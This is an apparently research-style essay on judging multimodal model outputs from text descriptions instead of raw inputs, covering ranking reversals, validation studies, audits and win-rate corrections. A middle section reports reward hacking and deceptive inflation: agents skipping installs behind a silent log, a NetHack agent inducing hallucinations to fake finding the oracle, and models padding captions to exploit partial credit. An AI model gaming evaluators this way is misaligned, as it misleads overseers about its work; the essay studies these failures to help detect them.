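Model B is better by 12.5 points, but a judge that checks only captioned details scores model A higher, 90% to 85%. Model A still scores higher if the judge accepts all claims about uncaptioned details (95% to 92.5%) or rejects them all (45% to 42.5%).

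The formula explains the reversal. A judge that accepts every claim about details the caption omits catches 43% of B's false claims but only 17% of A's, because most of A's mistakes are about such details.

More generally, let f be the share of claims about captioned details, and let g and h be model A's lead on captioned and other details. A's true lead is

f·g + (1 − f)·h.

The judge's ranking depends only on g, so it is correct if g and h have the same sign, or if the captioned part outweighs the rest. Here g is 5 points and h is −30, so A would be better only if captioned details made up more than six-sevenths of the claims.

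A model trained on captions could well resemble model A. LLaVA-Hound-SFT, for example, led Video-LLaVA by far less on existing questions than on questions written from captions. If the two models had been closer, their order could easily have reversed.

### Has anyone validated a description judge across models?

A proper validation would take many pairs of models that differ by one kind of change, such as a new round of fine-tuning, and score each pair both from descriptions and from the raw input. Each model should appear in only one pair. Comparing 14 models with one another gives 91 pairs, but a mistake about one model affects 13 of them.

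Measuring this correlation would take a lot of human scoring. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that 200 comparisons still leave a typical error of about 0.17 in the squared correlation when the true value is 0.5 and noise accounts for half the variance in each measurement. If the fine-tuned models' true pass rates typically differ by about 2 points, 1,000 human scores per model would leave an error of about 2 points on each difference. At that rate, 200 separate pairs of models would need 400,000 human scores. Testing would be much cheaper on tasks with an automatic check, such as whether an agent changed the right setting.

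No one appears to have published this kind of validation for description judges. Earlier work mostly checked the judge on individual responses. In *AIR-Bench* (2024), for example, people listened to recordings and compared answers from four systems in pairs. Their preferences matched GPT-4's scores more than 70% of the time, but four systems are too few to show whether differences in average score predict differences in quality.

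The closest published test is in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark evaluates systems that take a recording and describe how the person speaks. Three text models score each description without the audio, using written data about the recording that includes the speaker's accent, pitch and emotion. To check the scores, 13 listeners heard 100 recordings and chose between two systems' descriptions of each.

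The combined judges agreed with the majority of listeners on 85.9% of the pairs. Agreement was 73.3% when the judges' scores were nearly equal and 93.3% when they were furthest apart. The study also compared how the judges and listeners ranked 14 systems (13 models and a set of reference descriptions). The rank correlation was 0.895, but the two rankings put 10 of the 91 pairs of systems in opposite orders.

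The ranking mixes very different systems, so a high correlation is easier to reach than it would be among versions of one model. The ranking is also noisy because each system contributed only about 14 descriptions on average, and the study did not correct for that noise.

One result suggests that the judges favor descriptions written from the same kind of data they read. A text model wrote the reference descriptions from such data, and the judges gave them an average of 9.86 out of 10, compared with 6.32 for the best general audio model, MOSS-Audio. Listeners ranked MOSS-Audio slightly higher than the references, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

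The judges did better at detecting an improvement to a single model. Training the audio model SALMONN to describe speaking styles raised its average score from 4.68 to as much as 7.35. Both the judges and the listeners placed the original among the bottom five systems and the trained versions above those five. But this was a large improvement. The trained versions' average scores were within 0.34 points of one another, and Chandra and colleagues do not report whether listeners could also tell these versions apart.

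## What happens when a model is trained against a description judge?

Researchers usually test a description judge on responses that were not optimized for its score. Best-of-n sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning then favour whatever the judge scores highest. A judge can rank ordinary responses well and still be wrong about the ones these methods produce.

### Choosing the best of n

A response's true score can be written as R = V + H. V is the part the judge can check against the description, such as what the woman in the cup video does. H is the part it can't check, such as the colours. If the judge measures V perfectly and has no information about H, best-of-n sampling returns the response with the highest V.

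If V follows a normal distribution, the winner's V averages mₙ standard deviations above the mean, where m₂ is 0.56, m₄ is 1.03 and m₁₆ is 1.77. If V and H are uncorrelated, choosing by V does not change H on average. The true score therefore rises by as much as V, so the judge is useful even though it ignores H.

If V and H are correlated, choosing a high V also changes H. Let σ_V and σ_H be their standard deviations and ρ their correlation. When the two are jointly normal,

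average change in R = mₙ(σ_V + ρσ_H).

Suppose ρ is −0.5 and H has three times the standard deviation of V. Measured in standard deviations of V, choosing the response with the highest description score out of 16 raises V by 1.77 and lowers H by 2.65, so the true score falls by 0.88. The description score rises by 1.77 whether or not the true score falls.

Selection does harm when

ρ < −σ_V/σ_H,

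which is possible only if H varies more than V. A negative correlation can arise simply because responses have limited length. A response that covers every captioned action has less room for colours.

In this model, a larger n makes the gain or loss bigger but never turns one into the other. The harmful judge in the example would put about 56% of random pairs in the wrong order, so a check on ordinary responses would reveal the problem if it compared responses to the same input. The model also implies that a judge achieves a fraction of the gain from perfect selection, and that this fraction equals the correlation between S and R among responses to one input. That roughly fits Landesberg's test of GPT-5, where the correlation was 0.27 and the fraction was 21%.

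### When a valid judge stops being valid

The relationship between V and H need not be linear. Suppose that H stays the same until V is one standard deviation above its mean, then falls by three units for each further unit of V. This could happen if responses first describe the captioned actions more fully, then drop correct details to say even more about those actions. The table shows the average change from a single random response, in standard deviations of V.

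| Number of candidates | Change in V | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.34 |
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.40 |
| 8 | +1.42 | +0.17 |
| 16 | +1.77 | −0.32 |

This judge would pass a test on random pairs, because there it picks the better of only two responses. It does harm only when it picks from many more.

Training can push further than selection. Even the best of 100 responses raises V by only 2.5 standard deviations, and the original model wrote every candidate. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀. Its ideal result is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to

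π₀(y|x,q) · exp(S(c,q,y)/β).

If V and H are jointly normal under the starting model and the judge measures V, this raises the average V by σ_V²/β and changes the average true score by (σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_H)/β. The condition for harm is the same as before, but the size of the change grows without limit as β shrinks. Training may also produce kinds of responses that the starting model almost never wrote, and nobody has measured ρ for those. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training tends to push models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are often easier to get there.

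### Learning from an observer who sees only part

Lang and colleagues, whose evaluator has to guess at the events that a log doesn't show, also prove what can go wrong when that evaluator's feedback trains the agent. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, O(s) what the evaluator observes of it, and B(s′|O(s)) the evaluator's belief that the events were s′. The agent itself sees everything. To the evaluator, the sequence is worth

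G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′|O(s)) · G(s′).

The evaluator compares pairs of observations and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value. With enough comparisons, a standard reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Training on that reward model therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the agent's behaviour, instead of the intended J, the average of G. The same applies to DPO.

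Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with a truly optimal one. The agent shows *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the optimal agent. It shows *overjustification* if E⁻ and J are both lower, meaning that it does worse work so that the evaluator will underestimate its results less. The word "deceptive" refers to the evaluator's false beliefs, and the definition doesn't require the agent to intend them.

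Their main theorem applies when events fully determine the observations. If the agent that looks best to the evaluator is not optimal, and the optimal agent does not look best, then the agent that looks best must show at least one of the two failures. Its J_obs is higher than the optimal agent's and its J is lower, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which means it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

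In one example, an agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a software library. The log normally records only errors, so it looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or skips it. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. The best behaviour is to install NumPy and keep the normal log.

In simulations, the result depended on how the evaluator interpreted a silent log. When the evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the evaluator was 10% sure, the agent installed NumPy but produced the long log.

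A learning system that knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes do better. Write those beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for individual states into values for whole sequences. The evaluator's choices determine G up to a constant exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Here ker B contains every change to sequence values that leaves all of the evaluator's expected values the same, and im Γ contains every set of sequence values that rewards for individual states can produce. No amount of feedback can detect a non-zero change that belongs to both.

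The NumPy example meets this condition, but the earlier example of an agent that can hide error messages does not. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, a system given the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, because under their theory the feedback should have left the values ambiguous.

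### The same failures with captions

Lang and colleagues don't discuss captions, so their results apply to a description judge only by analogy. The caption and the response take the place of the observation, and the true score takes the place of G. The model being trained normally doesn't see the caption, but over thousands of examples it can learn which details captions usually contain.

With a lenient judge, the likely failure is deceptive inflation, in which the model raises its score by adding plausible details of a kind that captions rarely mention. The model can also learn the describer's habitual mistakes. If the describer regularly mislabels loading spinners as gear icons, training rewards the model for doing the same.

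With a strict judge, the likely failure is overjustification, in which the model learns to leave out correct observations of a kind that captions usually omit. The judge then underestimates fewer responses, so its scores may become more accurate while the responses become less useful. Detecting this requires tracking the true scores during training, as well as comparing them with the description scores.

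The result about recovering true values applies less well to description judges. In the software examples, the learning system lacks information about how much the evaluator values each outcome. A description judge may already favour the right colour over the wrong one and lack only the information about which colour is right, which modelling its beliefs doesn't supply.

### An agent that changed what the game displayed

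*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which a reward other than the description judge's failed, although it looks like an agent fooling that judge. The agents played NetHack, a dungeon game that displays a short message such as "The door opens." on 10% to 20% of its screens. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. The reward model received only the messages, while the agent also received the screen and its character's statistics.

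An agent trained only on this reward earned a higher game score than one trained on the game score directly.

One task gives 50 points for finding a character called the oracle, who is more than five levels down. An agent trained on the sum of the message reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time, where earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But it usually got the points without reaching the real oracle, and it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. While a character hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other characters, so the agent stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster appeared on the screen as the oracle.

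The trick exploited the task reward, which checks whether a nearby character looks like the oracle, rather than the reward learned from messages. The message reward still contributed, since an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, probably because it lacked the skills to survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because neither reward produced the behaviour by itself. When they reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning much, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

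The case is therefore weak evidence against rewards based on captions. The game generates its own messages, so there was no describer to make mistakes. But the task reward relied on what the screen displayed instead of the actual state of the game. A judge that reads descriptions of a computer agent's screenshots has the same weakness, but a judge of answers about a fixed video does not.

### Rewards that check an image through text

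In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes on a task that required answering harmless questions about images and refusing harmful ones. The main experiments compared three automatic rewards, none of which took the image as input during training.

The first reward used only a risk label and whether the response contained a refusal. The model gained 3 points for refusing a harmful question and lost 3 for failing to refuse it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless question and lost 1.5 for refusing it. About 36% of the questions in the main training set were harmful, so refusing everything scored slightly higher than answering everything.

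The second reward reduced these amounts and added points for words that matched a reference answer. The third also used a list of about 19 things visible in the image, which a vision-language model had written before training. This reward gave points for mentioning things on the list and deducted points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. It is the closest of the three to a description judge, although it matches words without interpreting them.

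With access to each image, a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored the quality of responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10. The average change in this score is called the reward-oracle gap, although it doesn't include the training reward. With the first reward and the smallest model, the reward rose throughout training while judged quality fell by 0.98 points.

The same evaluator also flagged responses as reward hacking if, for example, they refused without reason or ignored the question. The table shows the percentage it flagged on 320 test questions.

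| Reward based on | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk label | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Risk label and reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| The same plus a list of visible things | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models and the reference answer both helped. With the second reward, average quality improved at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, although 26% to 42% of individual responses got worse. With the first reward, average quality fell by 0.64 points even for the largest model. Adding questions whose risk was ambiguous raised the share of flagged responses by up to 9 percentage points, with the largest increase for the smallest model trained with the third reward.

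The list of visible things seems to have done slight harm. Flagged responses rose by only 7 to 11 out of 320 at each size, which could be chance, but they rose at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues suggest that models learned to mention listed objects without using the image properly. The flags mostly concern refusals and generic answers, so they are not a direct test of this explanation.

The researchers also tried a reward that checked the image itself, but only on chart questions, where it reduced the flagged share from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. That may well be true, but the comparison can't establish it because the task changed along with the verifier. The same model also checked the image during training and evaluated the results, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well with that model.

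The results also depended on the training algorithm. In a separate stress test, the reward strongly favoured one exact refusal sentence. The evaluator flagged 48% to 53% of responses from models trained with GRPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments, and 67% to 68% of those from models trained with RLOO.

### Giving the judge both the image and a caption

An earlier project gave a judge captions as well as the image to make it harder to fool. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human preferences. In early experiments, this reward model saw the image but sometimes missed invented details. They therefore also gave it five human-written captions of the image or, for some questions, written explanations of the answer, and called the method Fact-RLHF.

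The table compares versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, MMHal-Bench measures how well the model avoids hallucination, and MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Higher is better on all three.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Reward model with the image | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
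| Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved general answer quality without reducing hallucination. Sun and colleagues found that the model had learned to get higher rewards by writing longer answers. Fact-RLHF improved both scores, but the captions may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with known answers, and the comparison doesn't separate these changes. The length penalty may be especially important, because short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

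MMHal-Bench also uses a description judge. GPT-4 grades each response using the names of objects in the image and a human-written answer. GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether responses from two models contained hallucinations, but the researchers don't report the same check for the model trained with Fact-RLHF, whose responses might be harder to grade.

Newer designs use the caption to decide what to check, then check it against the image or video itself. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits each generated caption into single claims and uses a vision-language model to check every claim against the video. A claim earns full credit if the video supports it and it matches a claim in a reference caption, half credit if the video supports it but the reference caption omits it, and no credit if the video doesn't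 support it.

Gao and colleagues found that the model exploited the half credit by adding redundant details. Suppose a caption makes 10 claims in some category, of which the video supports 8 and the reference matches 5, and the reference has 9 claims in total. The reward's recall score, which measures coverage, adds half of the 3 supported claims that the reference lacks to both the matches and the total, giving (5 + 1.5)/(9 + 1.5) = 0.62. Adding 20 more correct but trivial claims would raise the score to 0.80, although the caption would still miss the same 4 reference claims. Gao and colleagues therefore capped the extra credit. With the cap, the same additions would raise the score only to 0.64.

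The researchers compared their reward, CuRe, with a reward that gives one score to the whole caption. On DREAM-1K, a video captioning benchmark, precision was 31.4% before reinforcement learning, 36.5% with the whole-caption reward and 48.2% with CuRe. Recall fell slightly, from 38.8% to 38.4% with the whole-caption reward and 36.3% with CuRe. The model trained with CuRe described far fewer unsupported events, but also missed a few more of the events in the benchmark's reference descriptions. The experiment shows the benefit of checking separate claims and calibrating the credit for them. It doesn't show how much the video contributed, since the researchers didn't test CuRe without the video.

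*VCap* does include such a test, so it is the most direct evidence here on training against descriptions. *VCap* retrained the same image captioning model with a reward model that received only a reference caption, only the image, or both. The table shows average scores on two captioning benchmarks, CapMAS and DecapBench, and the CapMAS score for factual accuracy.

| Reward model received | CapMAS | Factual accuracy | DecapBench |
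|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 76.3 | 69.2 |
| Reference caption only | 81.0 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| Both | 81.5 | 81.5 | 73.3 |

The reward based only on captions worked much better than the one based only on the image, and on CapMAS it came close to the reward that used both. Like the gains of LLaVA-Hound-DPO, this shows that training against descriptions can improve a model. The result is surprising because the untrained model had written the reference captions itself. This may be because details that appear in two separate captions of the same image are more likely to be correct, so rewarding agreement favours accurate claims. It would also reinforce any mistake that the model makes consistently.

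The conditions favoured captions. The task was to describe the whole image, so the reference caption had much of the same content as the response, which is less likely when users ask about small details. Training was also limited to one pass over about 29,000 images. The scores come from the end of that pass, so they can't show whether quality had already peaked or would have fallen with more training.

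## How can ranking reversals be detected?

Scores based on descriptions can rise during training whether or not the responses improve, so they aren't enough to detect a reversal. Running the describer and the judge additional times can show where reversals are likely, without new human labels. To measure how often reversals happen, someone has to score a sample of responses using the raw input instead of the description.

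### Checks without new labels

The easiest check is to test whether the description contains what the judge needs. A text model receives the question and the description, and either answers or chooses "cannot answer". From the cup caption, it can identify what the woman puts on the table but not the object's colour. A more precise version tests only the points on which two responses differ. For each point, the text model classifies the description as supporting one response, supporting the other or not settling the point. The share of pairs left unsettled is a rough estimate of how often the judge has to guess.

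The text model may be able to answer without the description, so the developer should also run the check with the description removed. The check detects omissions and vague wording, but not invented details. The caption with "a small gear icon" beside the cursor would pass, even though the icon was a loading spinner.

A check that takes slightly more work is to change the description and count how many preferences change. The developer can use a second describer, ask for more detail, or remove the description. If most preferences stay the same without a description, the judge is relying mainly on the question and the responses. Replacing the caption with the image, as Ahmed and colleagues did, is a stronger version of this check.

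Some preferences change for reasons unrelated to the description. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), five judges chose which of two images better matched a caption, and all five favoured the image shown first. The most affected judge agreed with people's choice in 86.4% of cases when the image people preferred came first and 43.3% when it came second. Combining its verdicts from both orders raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%. A developer should use both orders, and also rerun the judge on the original description to measure how often its preferences change anyway. If a new description changes 18% of preferences and a plain rerun changes 8%, about 10 percentage points are due to the new description.

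When a reward model's preference changes with the describer, the change doesn't show which verdict was right. Getting the same preference from two describers' descriptions is only weak evidence that it is correct, because both describers can omit the same detail or make the same mistake.

The developer can also keep the description fixed and change the raw input so that the right answer changes. For example, recolouring the cup from red to blue changes the correct answer from "a red cup" to "a blue cup", but the original caption still fits. The description judge gives the same scores as before, so unless it scores both answers equally, it ranks them wrongly for one of the two videos.

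A developer can edit a video, for example by changing an object's colour, and run the describer again on the edited version. If the new caption still doesn't mention the colour, the developer has found a blind spot. Repeating this with edits to position, order of events and tone of voice shows which kinds of detail the descriptions lose. No human has to label the answers, because whoever makes the edit knows what changed. But the test doesn't show how often these details matter in real questions.

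Changing the input can also show whether a raw-input judge uses it. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for judges that compare images, includes a crude version of this test that replaces the images with those from another question. A judge that relies on the images should then do no better than chance.

### Same words, different voice

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) presents a more careful test for judges of spoken replies. Each item has two recordings of the same words (A⁰ and A¹) and two replies (R⁰ and R¹), one suited to each recording. A judge that goes only by the words has no basis for changing its choice between recordings, so it gets half of its choices right.

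The simpler task uses 189 sentences, each spoken in two versions with contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. A speech generator produced the recordings because actors in the source collection often failed to make the emotion clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies that fit each emotion without naming it.

The harder task uses 500 pairs of conversations in which the user's mood changes at different points. In one pair, both conversations have the same transcript, in which the assistant can't find a cheap seafood restaurant and later gives an unclear answer about whether a guest house has clean bathrooms. The better reply acknowledges the failed restaurant search if the user sounds upset from that point onwards, but apologises for the bathroom answer if the user sounds upset only at the end.

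Miller and colleagues tested 11 judges in two formats. In the pairwise format, the judge receives one recording and chooses between two replies, as in ordinary judging. In the matching format, it receives the recordings for both replies and matches each reply to its recording. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both formats. The table shows accuracy when judges were prompted to focus on tone or on when the mood changed.

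| Judge | Sentences, pairwise | Sentences, matching | Conversations, pairwise | Conversations, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |

The Gemini models could often tell the recordings apart when they heard both, but used the difference much less when they heard only one. Three Gemini models also rated each reply separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to how a reward model works. Their accuracy on the conversations was between 48.8% and 52.4%.

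Part of the gap between the formats may come from a general preference for one reply. Let s(A,R) be the judge's score for reply R to recording A. The pairwise choice for A⁰ depends on

s(A⁰,R⁰) − s(A⁰,R¹).

If the judge likes R⁰ much better whatever the recording, it chooses R⁰ both times and is right once. Matching depends on

s(A⁰,R⁰) + s(A¹,R¹) − s(A⁰,R¹) − s(A¹,R⁰),

where a general preference for either reply cancels. Miller and colleagues checked the replies for differences in quality and considered them balanced. But in at least half of the pairs, an AI grader's ratings of the two replies for relevance differed by a point or more on a five-point scale, which leaves room for such a preference.

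### Failing to hear and failing to judge

A wrong choice could mean that the judge misidentified the emotion, or that it identified the emotion correctly and still chose badly. Miller and colleagues separate these cases with two further tests on each item. In the perception test, the judge receives the recording and chooses between two emotions. In the response test, it receives the words and the correct emotion as text and chooses between the two replies.

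On the sentences, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.5% of the time on the perception test and 96.6% on the response test. GPT-4o scored 59.0% and 92.6%. Both usually picked the reply that suited a given emotion, so GPT-4o's main problem was identifying the emotion. Gemini 3 Pro identified it more often but didn't always use it. Even when it passed both tests, it failed the ordinary pairwise judgement 26% of the time. The open model DeSTA2.5-Audio failed 51% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Guessing can also produce passes, so some of the items on which a judge passed all three tests must be lucky guesses.

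The conversations were harder both to hear and to reason about. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, even when it was given the correct emotion for every turn as text.

The study also includes a description judge, in which each model labelled the emotion in a recording, then chose between the replies using only the transcript and its own label. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the sentences rose from 65.3% to 74.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.1% to 78.4%. GPT-4o, whose labels were often wrong, improved by only about 2 points. The replies were also text in this version, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. But a model can judge better from its own description than from the recording, perhaps because an emotion is harder to overlook once it is written down.

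Synthetic speech doesn't seem to explain the failures, because real recordings of the sentences gave a very similar pattern of errors. But the emotions were sometimes hard for people to hear, and the median listener was right on 63% of the sentences, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The median listener was right on 90% of the conversations, far above any judge.

A related test compares a judge's accuracy on pairs of recordings that share a transcript with its accuracy on pairs that don't. In *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two recordings better matched a requested speaking style, allowing ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 83.8% of pairs with the same words and 36.6% of pairs with different words, while people did equally well on both. Jeon and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the text.

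Ties probably explain most of that drop. Based on the published scores, almost all of the tied pairs appear to have had different words, and Gemini recognised only 18% of ties. If every tied pair had different words, its accuracy on the untied pairs would fall only from about 84% to 74%. Such tests should report ties separately, because a judge that rarely declares ties can otherwise appear to rely on words.

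### Drawing an audit sample

None of these checks measures how often the judge reverses real pairs. To measure that, a developer needs an audit sample drawn at random from the comparisons the judge will decide. These are the training pairs in DPO and, in best-of-n sampling, the leading candidates, which are harder to order than random responses.

People then score both responses from the raw input, without seeing the description scores or the names of the models. They also shouldn't see the description first, because it could influence what they notice.

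Suppose the audit finds 30 reversals in 200 pairs, or 15%. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.05,

so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. Finding no reversals doesn't mean there are none. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 pairs would contain no reversals about 5% of the time, so a clean audit of that size still allows a rate of about 1%.

A breakdown of the reversals is more useful than the total. Suppose the description covers the deciding point in 140 of the 200 pairs, and 9 of those pairs are reversed (6%), compared with 21 of the other 60 (35%). Better descriptions would then help more than a better text model. Breaking the results down by question type may also show that most of those 21 reversals involve small text or counting. Estimates from these smaller groups are less certain, and the 35% already has a margin of error of 12 points.

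The audit should also record which model each reversal favours. If 15 of the 30 favour model A and 15 favour model B, they cancel out when the models are compared. If 24 favour A and 6 favour B, the judge has overstated A's win rate by (24 − 6)/200, or 9 points. An imbalance this large would occur by chance in about one audit in 700.

The checks without labels can direct some of the effort. Suppose they flag 20% of pairs as doubtful, and people audit 100 flagged pairs and 100 others. If they find 40 reversals in the first group and 5 in the second, the overall rate is

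0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

Dividing 45 by 200 gives 22.5%, which is too high an estimate for the full set because doubtful pairs make up a much larger share of the sample. Auditing only the flagged pairs would miss mistakes that all the describers share.

Small differences in a judge's accuracy between models are much more expensive to find. A 3-point loss of sensitivity was enough to reverse two close models in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.87 at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs about

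(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

truly good responses from each model. If 65% of responses are good, people have to score about 2,700 from each model to find that many. A typical audit of a few hundred responses can therefore find a large bias but can't rule out one that would reverse a close comparison.

### Who supplies the true score?

People also make mistakes, and in an audit each mistake can look like a reversal. If people choose the wrong response in a fraction e of pairs, independently of the judge, an observed reversal rate r_obs corresponds to a true rate of

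(r_obs − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the observed reversal rate is 15% and people misjudge 5% of pairs, the true rate is about 11%. But if people misread a detail in the same way as the describer, the corrected rate is too low, because the resulting reversals go undetected.

Some details are hard for anyone to judge. The six human raters in the study by Jeon and colleagues had a kappa of 0.67 overall but only 0.365 when judging which speaker sounded closer to a requested age. They matched the recorded age labels 52.7% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A majority vote reduces random disagreement but doesn't help if most listeners mishear.

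Where possible, the true score should come from an automatic check or a deliberate edit. For other questions, raters can list the points on which the responses differ, then replay the clip or enlarge the image to check each one, which helps them find details they would miss in a single viewing. At least two raters should work independently, and a third should resolve factual disagreements. When raters disagree about taste, such as whether a reply is too formal, there may be no single true order, and the audit should report the disagreement.

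Raters should also be able to answer "equal" or "can't tell". If they have to choose, their guesses count as reversals about half the time.

Sometimes an existing answer key can serve as the ground truth, and raters can check it. In *VisionQ*, the key comes from the papers in which the images first appeared. Two people with a background in computer vision answered 126 of the 309 questions without seeing the key. A judge that picks a different image from the key is probably wrong if both people agreed with the key. If they didn't both agree, the image may not show what its source paper says it does.

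### Correcting a win rate

An audit can also correct the judge's averages. The judge scores thousands of responses cheaply, and the audit estimates how far off its average is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining the judge's scores with the audit results.

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error in the audit from its average over everything else:

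corrected rate = judge's rate − average of (judge's verdict − true verdict).

Suppose the judge prefers model A in 56% of 5,000 pairs, and the audit of 200 pairs shows that it overstates A's win rate by 9 points. The corrected rate is 47%, which puts A behind, but the margin of error is about 5.4 points, so the order is still uncertain. The margin would be about 7 points with only the 200 human verdicts.

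The older Rogan–Gladen method, from medical testing, uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction for human errors above is a special case of this formula. The method works poorly with weak judges because the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and any error in the numerator becomes five times larger.

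A more efficient method uses the audit to estimate the probability that a response is good given each verdict. It averages those probabilities over all the responses, then adds the average error that remains in the audit. Chen and colleagues prove that no other standard method gives a smaller error in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference does equally well.

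Tests of the methods used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes as the audit. The 90% intervals from the efficient methods were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Plain prediction-powered inference gave widths of 35 to 44 points, and Rogan–Gladen 76 to 96. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

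Even the best intervals were too wide to settle these comparisons, because the true win rates were between 45% and 52%. The methods make good use of 40 or 50 labels, but a close comparison still needs hundreds.

All of these methods treat the audited responses as a random sample of the ones being corrected, so auditing one model and applying the result to another is risky. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.44 when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from about 50 labels, so part of the difference is noise.

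Rogan–Gladen can be more accurate when the audit contains the wrong mix of good and bad cases, because it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity, rather than the mix, are the same in the audit and in the data being evaluated. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with data in which 51% of the true verdicts were positive. When only 30% of the audited cases were positive, their own method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within 1 point.

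### Testing each model for leftover bias

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, handles continuous scores. It fits a curve f that converts the cheap judge's score into an expected true score and never falls as the judge's score rises. It then estimates a model's quality as

average of f(S) over all its responses + average of (R − f(S)) over the labelled ones.

A curve fitted to one model's responses may not fit another's. The method therefore tests whether the average of R − f(S) is zero for each new model, using perhaps 50 to 200 labels. If the average isn't zero, the developer should refit the curve or stop reporting that model's estimated quality.

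The main experiment used five systems and 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the "true" scores. When labels covered 5% of about 5,000 responses per system, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. Across all sample sizes and label shares, it averaged 94%, compared with 91% for uncorrected scores. The error margins improved more. The 95% intervals from uncorrected scores never contained the true average, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

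The test detected one system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, its corrected scores were still 0.31 too high on average, although it remained in last place. Four of the ten pairs of systems include it and were therefore easy to order. Another pair is the same model run twice, so its correct order is mostly chance. The average accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy on close comparisons between different models.

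The test is also less sensitive to small biases than this example suggests. If the leftover errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of about 0.06. Detecting a bias of 0.02 takes nearly 800 labels. The average can hide errors that cancel. A description judge that overrates answers about actions by 0.1 and underrates answers about colours by 0.1 would pass if the two types of answer were equally common, so it is better to test each type of question separately.

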